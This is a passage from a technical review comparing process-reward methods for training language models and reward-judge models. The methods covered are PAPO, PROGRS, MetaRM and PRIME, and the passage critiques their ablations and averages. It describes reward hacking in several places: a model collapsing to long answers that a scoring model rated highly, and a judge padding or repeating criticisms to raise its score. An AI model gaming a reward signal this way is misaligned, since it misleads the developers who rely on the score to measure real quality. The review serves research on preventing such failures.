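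On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% with PAPO, 46.3% with outcome rewards alone and 46.7% with the multiplied reward. With the process score alone, the model peaked at 44.0% and then fell to 2.4% as it learned to write long answers that the scoring model rated highly.

Tan's group attribute much of PAPO's gain to problems where every answer is correct, since outcome rewards give no learning signal there. With outcome rewards, the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while with PAPO it was about 44%. But PAPO's lead over the multiplied reward must start in groups with both correct and wrong answers, where separate normalisation gives the process score more influence. When all eight answers are correct, the multiplied reward equals the process score, so it produces the same advantages as PAPO,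 and when all eight are wrong, both methods give zero advantage.

The content of the scores mattered too. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers and kept the same normalisation, the model did worse than with outcome rewards alone.

In large groups, separate normalisation can discourage a correct answer with flawed reasoning more than a wrong answer. Suppose eight of sixteen solutions are correct and only one of those eight has flawed reasoning. That solution has an outcome advantage of +1 and a process advantage of −2.65, for a total of −1.65, while each wrong solution gets −1. This can't happen with the eight rollouts that Tan's group used by default.

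PAPO would also widen the gap between the two halves of a split training set. The flawed correct solutions in the example have an advantage of +0.58 without process scores. In the labelled half, PAPO would give them −0.84 instead of −0.30, so the method is safer when every example has a process score.

PROGRS, a method from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, adds a weighted process bonus to an ordinary outcome advantage. Before weighting, the bonus is the process score if the solution is correct, and the process score minus the average for the group's wrong solutions if it is wrong. In the problem with four positive numbers, the wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so the unweighted bonus for the well-written wrong solution shrinks from 0.736 to 0.093.

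Process scores improved accuracy only when they were centred. With eight rollouts per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% on MATH-500 with outcome rewards alone, 67.8% with uncentred process scores and 74.9% with centred ones. The gains were less general for a 7-billion-parameter model, which improved on three benchmarks but scored below one of the outcome-only runs on the other three.

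The paper's explanation for this is doubtful. It argues that centring reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true of subtracting a constant from the score of every solution. But an equal bonus for wrong solutions alone makes wrong answers more likely on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} \nabla \log \pi(o_i)\right] = K\,\nabla P(\text{wrong})$$

where $K$ is the number of rollouts, $\pi(o_i)$ is the probability of solution $i$, and $P(\text{wrong})$ is the model's chance of answering wrongly. The right-hand side isn't zero unless training can't change that chance. Centring therefore removes a real push towards wrong answers, which is a better explanation for a seven-point difference than less noise.

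Some conflict remains after centring. If all eight solutions are wrong, the outcome advantages are zero, but the well-written solution still gets a small positive advantage from the process reward. This may be useful if good steps bring the model closer to a correct answer, but it can also reinforce a convincing mistake.

The two methods treat correct solutions differently. PAPO compares them with each other, while Rezaei Ravari's group left the scores uncentred because centring had worsened preliminary results. The groups used different process scorers and base models, so their results don't show which choice is better.

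### Choosing the process weight

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the process weight from 0 to 1 in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, a controlled study of logical reasoning. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on generated stories in which people give, sell, lend and break objects. Deductive questions ask, for example, who owns an object at the end, and abductive questions ask for a missing event. Other questions ask the model to infer a rule about family relationships or complete an analogy. A program checks the model's written steps against the correct ones, so the process score doesn't depend on a learned scorer that the model could exploit.

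The reward is outcome-gated. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer with matching steps earns 1, and a correct answer without them earns $1 - w$. The researchers tried $w$ values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with two mixtures of training data.

With a weight of 0, training made the model worse at abductive questions than before. A weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent this. Deductive performance was best at 0.8. The model improved on family rules and analogies at every weight, but the gains fluctuated at weights above 0.2.

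These weights translate directly into the critique bonus λ in Wang's formula. GRPO cancels the overall scale, so only the ratio between the two rewards for a correct answer matters:

$$\frac{1}{1-w} = 1 + \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A weight of 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 0.25, and 0.8 to a λ of 4. Wang's group capped λ at 1, equivalent to a weight of 0.5. The average bonus of 0.5 in the earlier example of split rewards corresponds to a weight of about 0.33.

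A partial bonus could explain the result of the split experiment if performance dipped at intermediate weights. But on abductive questions, a small process weight was much better than none. The peak at 0.8 for deductive questions doesn't suggest a dip either, though the fluctuations on the other two kinds of question could hide a small one.

The comparison has limits. Zhu and colleagues count a solution as correct only if both the answer and the steps match, which favours training that rewards the steps, whereas Wang's benchmarks test only verdicts. The model is also tiny, and each result comes from a single training run.

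Zhu's group and Ye's group both gave the process score a weight of 0.8, but Zhu's results were good and Ye's were bad. Zhu's group checked the steps exactly and gave no reward for wrong answers, while Ye's blended reward used a learned scorer, so wrong answers earned reward when their steps looked good.

### Scoring written reasoning

Even an accurate process score covers only what the model writes down. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' written reasoning often did not reveal the considerations behind their behaviour. If the written steps are sound, such an omission doesn't lower the process score.

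The same limit applies to Wang's judges, because a critique may match the annotator's without giving the reasons that led to the verdict.

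## Predicting process rewards for examples that lack them

Only 22% of the comparisons in Wang's full training mixture had human critiques, so the researchers could not calculate the combined reward for the rest. They estimated it with MetaRM, a second model that reads a judge's critique and predicts the reward the judgement would have earned if an annotator had also critiqued that comparison. Labelled and unlabelled comparisons then have nearly the same reward definition, and judges trained this way did better than judges trained with split rewards.

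### What MetaRM learns

Wang and colleagues build MetaRM from the same base model as the judge, but replace the final layer with one that outputs a single number. Its input includes the user's prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique, but not a human critique or the label recording which response people preferred.

MetaRM learns from the labelled comparisons, where the full reward $R$ is known: 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict with a flawed critique, and 1 + λ for a right verdict with a sound one. Training minimises the average squared error

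$$\left(M(\text{prompt, responses, critique}) - R\right)^2$$

where $M$ is MetaRM's prediction.

MetaRM's training begins before the judge's, in a stage called the cold start. The untrained judge writes eight judgements of every labelled comparison, the scoring model compares each critique with the human one, and MetaRM trains on the results for three passes. With half of HelpSteer3 labelled, the judge writes about 145,000 judgements in this stage.

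### From prediction to reward

On an unlabelled comparison, the recorded preference still shows whether the verdict is right. MetaRM's prediction only sets the bonus:

$$R' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \min(\lambda, \max(0, M - 1)) & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

The first line is outcome gating, as on the labelled data. In the second line, clipping keeps the bonus between 0 and λ. (Wang's group describe both limits, but the formula they print has only the lower one.)

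Suppose λ is 0.5 and the judge writes four judgements of an unlabelled comparison:

| Verdict | MetaRM's prediction | Bonus | Final reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage with split rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.40 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Right | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 1.20 | none | 0 | −1.66 | −1.73 |

Split rewards treat the three right verdicts alike, while MetaRM gives the first one more than twice the advantage of the second.

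The third row shows a weakness in this design. A prediction below 1 means that MetaRM suspects the verdict is wrong, but the recorded preference has already settled that question. The doubt still cuts into the bonus. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average reward, which is

$$a(1 + \lambda s)$$

where $a$ is the chance, in MetaRM's estimate, that the verdict is right, and $s$ is the chance that the critique is sound if it is. With $a = 0.8$, $s = 0.75$ and λ = 0.5, the prediction is 1.10 and the bonus 0.10. Given that the verdict is right, the expected bonus should be 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If $a$ falls to 0.7, the prediction drops below 1 and the bonus disappears.

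On comparisons that are hard for MetaRM, the unlabelled data may therefore get little or no critique bonus, much as with split rewards. Training MetaRM only on correct verdicts, with the critique score as its target, would avoid this, but Wang's group did not test that variant.

### One training step

Online MetaRM keeps learning while the judge trains. Each step runs in this order:

1. The judge writes eight judgements of every comparison in the batch.
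2. The scoring model compares critiques with human ones on the labelled comparisons, which gives their rewards.
3. MetaRM trains on those judgements and rewards.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the judgements of the unlabelled comparisons.
5. GRPO updates the judge with both sets of rewards.

MetaRM learns before it scores, so its predictions reflect how the judge currently writes. With half the data labelled, a batch of 256 comparisons gives it about 1,000 newly scored judgements, compared with only about 450 in the full mixture.

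### Why a frozen predictor gets worse

Offline MetaRM stops learning after the cold start, when it has seen only critiques by the untrained judge. The judge's style then changes, and MetaRM has to score critiques unlike any in its training data. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse than ordinary drift would, because it makes MetaRM's mistakes more common as training goes on. If MetaRM overrates critiques with a particular feature, such as confident wording, those critiques earn a larger bonus and the judge writes more of them.

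Wang's group tracked this by having gemini-2.5-pro compare the same critiques with human ones and checking how often MetaRM's scores agreed. The offline and online versions started at about the same accuracy, but the offline version gradually became less accurate while the online version stayed accurate. The paper plots these curves but doesn't give the values in the text.

Online updates work because the same judge writes all the critiques. If its critiques develop a recurring flaw, the flaw will probably appear on labelled comparisons too, where MetaRM can learn from the human critiques to score it lower. MetaRM would not learn to do this for a flaw that appears only on unlabelled comparisons. Such a flaw could easily arise in a mixture where the maths and safety data have no human critiques. The accuracy check would not detect it either, because it used HelpSteer3's validation set, which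 comes from the same source as the labelled data.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

Wang's group describe two cases of reward hacking, neither of which began with MetaRM's mistakes. When they scored critiques by recall alone, the judge listed many criticisms to cover everything the annotator might have said. After they switched to F1 and added MetaRM, a longer run produced very long responses that repeated the same criticism.

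They fixed the repetition by changing the instructions to the scoring model, which scores only labelled comparisons. The change affects the unlabelled data through MetaRM, once MetaRM has trained on repetitive critiques with a process score of zero. A frozen MetaRM would have had few such examples to learn from unless the judge already repeated itself before training. This is a practical reason to keep updating MetaRM, even if its accuracy looks good at the start.

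### Other versions of MetaRM

The researchers also tried several changes to how the unlabelled half of HelpSteer3 gets its reward. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Reward on the unlabelled half | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Online MetaRM, as described above | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| MetaRM's prediction alone, ignoring the recorded preference | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| MetaRM's output rounded to 0 or 1 | 54.7% | not reported |
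| MetaRM built as a classifier | 54.0% | not reported |
| MetaRM updated faster, with two passes per step | 54.1% | not reported |

A human critique earns a bonus of 0 or λ, while MetaRM normally gives something in between, so rounding MetaRM's bonus should make rewards more consistent across the two halves of the training set. Rounding lowered the score by 0.8 points. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the rewards must match exactly. A graded bonus has the advantage of being smaller when MetaRM's prediction is uncertain, whereas rounding turns a prediction near the cutoff into the full bonus or none.

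Ignoring the recorded preference did not lower Qwen's accuracy, which suggests that MetaRM can often identify the right verdict without it. Llama's average accuracy fell by two points, which Wang's group interpret as a sign that MetaRM needs the outcome reward to stay reliable. But the whole drop comes from RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. On the other six benchmarks, Llama averaged 65.7% without the recorded preferences and 65.5% with them.

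### The ablations and a wrong average

For their main model, Wang's group trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the full mixture, then removed or changed one part of the method at a time. As noted earlier, the average they print for the full method is wrong:

| Version | Printed average | Average of the seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| No process reward | 61.6% | 61.6% |
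| No outcome gating | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MetaRM also trained on unlabelled data | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The May 2026 revision still has the wrong figure. With the correct figure, every part of the method appears to contribute less. The process reward adds 1.9 points instead of 3.2, and gating adds 0.6 instead of 2.0.

The process reward still improved all seven scores, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. However, this ablation removed the human and predicted critique scores together. To isolate MetaRM's contribution, the researchers would have had to train on the same mixture with human critique scores for HelpSteer3 and only outcome rewards for everything else.

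Without gating, a critique could earn credit even when its verdict was wrong. Wang's group calls the resulting loss of accuracy "substantial", which no longer fits a gap of 0.6 points, and the ungated version scored slightly higher than the full method on two benchmarks. The training curves are stronger evidence for gating. Both versions improved their critiques at first, but without gating the match with human critiques later stalled or declined. The researchers think gating kept training stable despite the scoring model's mistakes.

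In the last row, MetaRM also learned from comparisons without human critiques. The target was 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ/2 for a right one, which is halfway between the rewards for a flawed critique and a sound one. The paper swaps these two targets, apparently by mistake. Wang's group conclude from the lower score that HelpSteer3 alone has broad enough coverage to train MetaRM. With the corrected average, the difference is only 0.1 points, so the test doesn't show that either version is better.

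It was also a poor test of coverage. MetaRM can learn from the added targets which verdicts are right in new subjects, but not which critiques are sound, because every right verdict gets the same value.

Testing the finished judge on other tasks gives better evidence of transfer. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each task, and the judge picked one. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the model alone solved 77.1%. The score fell to 75.0% when a judge trained only on outcomes picked the answers, and rose to 86.0% when the full method's judge picked them. On competition maths, the outcome-only judge reached 66.0% and the full method's judge reached 67.6%.

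The critiques also seem to have become more useful. When gemini-2.5-pro revised answers using only a judge's critique, it reached 87.2% on HumanEval+ with critiques from the full method and 82.3% with critiques from the outcome-trained judge. HelpSteer3 includes some code, so part of the gain may come from its human critiques rather than from MetaRM's predictions.

### Training time

A training step for the 7-billion-parameter judge takes 156 seconds with outcome rewards alone. The full method takes 289 seconds if the scoring model starts after the judge finishes writing, but 196 seconds if the two run at the same time, which is 26% longer than with outcome rewards alone. For a 32-billion-parameter judge, the full method with the same overlap lengthens the step by 17%, from 655 seconds to 766.

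Training the smaller judge for the main run's 1,200 steps on 32 GPUs would take about 65 hours instead of 52. This excludes the cold start and the fees for the external scoring model. Wang's group suggest that a larger judge could compare the critiques itself, which would avoid the fees.

### Process rewards from outcome labels

MetaRM still has to learn from human critiques. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, a method that needs no process labels. It uses the implicit process reward model described earlier, which learns from final answers and scores every token.

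Applied to a single token $y_t$, its formula is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β is 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the token earns 0.05 × ln 1.5 = 0.02.

Adding up the token rewards gives a score for the whole solution, and a logistic function turns this score into a predicted chance that the answer is right. For example, if the token rewards in a solution's three steps add up to +0.6, −1.5 and +0.2, the total is −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to bring this prediction closer to the verifier's result, so every solution the policy generates becomes a new training example without anyone having to label it.

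PRIME then adds two advantages for each token, one from the token rewards from that point on and one from the verifier's outcome reward. Each has its own baseline, calculated from the other rollouts for the same problem, as in PURE. Every problem has both rewards, so the reward definition is the same across the training data.

#### Results

Cui's group fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter maths model on example solutions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on maths and programming problems. They report average scores over seven benchmarks of 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone after 240 steps. The second figure seems to be another error, because the seven scores beside it average 38.1%. That would reduce PRIME's lead from 4.1 points to 2.9. The fine-tuned model scored 28.8% before reinforcement learning, and PRIME reached about 44% after 592 steps.

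PRIME also learned faster. It needed 40% as many steps to match the training reward that the outcome-only run ended with.

As with MetaRM, a frozen reward model started out accurate and got worse, while one that kept learning improved. More surprisingly, training went better when the reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, and so initially gave every token a reward of zero, than when it had first learned from 500,000 extra solutions by other models. The researchers suspect that a copy of the policy is better suited to the policy's own outputs.

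PRIME normally scores each batch before updating its reward model on it, whereas MetaRM updates first. When Cui's group tried updating first in PRIME, the reward model became more accurate, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same. For MetaRM, continuing to update the reward model may therefore matter more than updating it before scoring.

PRIME would probably help a judge less than a maths model. Its token rewards reinforce whatever tends to precede a correct outcome, which in mathematics is mostly sound reasoning. A judge choosing between two responses is often right for the wrong reasons, so the token rewards could reinforce the same shortcuts as the outcome reward. Human critiques contain information that verdicts lack, and dividing the outcome reward among tokens cannot recover that information.

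### Problems with token-level scores

Most follow-ups from 2026 still learn process rewards from outcomes but question whether single tokens should receive them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that reward-model training checks only the total score for a solution, while reinforcement learning uses the separate token scores. In the example above, step scores of −0.7, 0 and 0 would give the same total as +0.6, −1.5 and +0.2, and so the same training loss, but would penalize the first step instead of the second. The paper proposes training the log-ratio to represent the value of a partial solution.

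PRIME's loss also puts equal pressure on every step. Its derivative with respect to any token's score is

$$\sigma(r(y)) - \text{outcome}$$

where $\sigma(r(y))$ is the predicted chance of success. If the example solution turns out to be wrong, this is 0.33 for every token, so training lowers the score of the good first step as firmly as that of the bad second one. The good step can recover only if similar steps also appear in correct solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes a process reward model that also trains on outcomes but learns how to assign credit.

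When an agent acts over several turns, one outcome reward has to be divided among even more tokens. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found token-level rewards noisy in this setting and got better results by scoring each step. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives each turn of a conversation one score, citing theoretical work in which token-level scores fitted their training data but often generalised poorly.

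*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gets a reward signal without training a separate reward model. It uses the log-ratio between a model already trained with reinforcement learning and a reference model to choose among an agent's attempts or to monitor the agent after deployment. This doesn't show that the same signal would be safe to train on.

### Errors that differ across the data

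Using predicted rewards can give the same behaviour different scores, even when the same reward rule applies to every example. On labelled comparisons, the critique score includes the scoring model's errors. On unlabelled comparisons, it also includes the errors of MetaRM, which was trained on the scoring model's results.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If MetaRM can't distinguish sound critiques of maths answers from flawed ones, squared-error training would lead it to predict about the same reward for both. All correct verdicts on maths answers would then get a similar bonus, so the maths comparisons would in effect have only an outcome reward. The training set would again have process rewards for some examples and not others, this time divided by subject.

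Confident errors are worse because they reinforce flawed critiques. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to reduce systematic errors in process reward models by training them to rank good steps above plausible bad ones. It also argues that developers should judge these models by the policies trained with them.

In the experiment where half of HelpSteer3 was labelled, the data was split at random, so MetaRM's errors would have been similar across subjects. Wang and colleagues warn that MetaRM's success on HelpSteer3 may not carry over to different kinds of data, and that people in other regions or cultures may not share the preferences behind HelpSteer3's critiques.

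PRIME's reward model learns from an outcome on every problem, so the training set is not split into labelled and unlabelled halves. The reward model's errors can still differ between types of problem. If it assigned credit well in algebra but badly in programming, it would reward careful work only in algebra. The verifier's outcome reward limits the harm because it is a separate term in every advantage.

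Checking for uneven errors takes new human labels. A developer could collect about 100 human critiques from each unlabelled source, keep them out of MetaRM's training, and compare MetaRM's bonuses with those the human critiques would give. The developer would have to repeat this as the judge changes. Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *DUAL RM*, call the wider difficulty the Matryoshka Doll Problem, because every model that checks rewards needs another to check it, and people have to keep supplying the labels.
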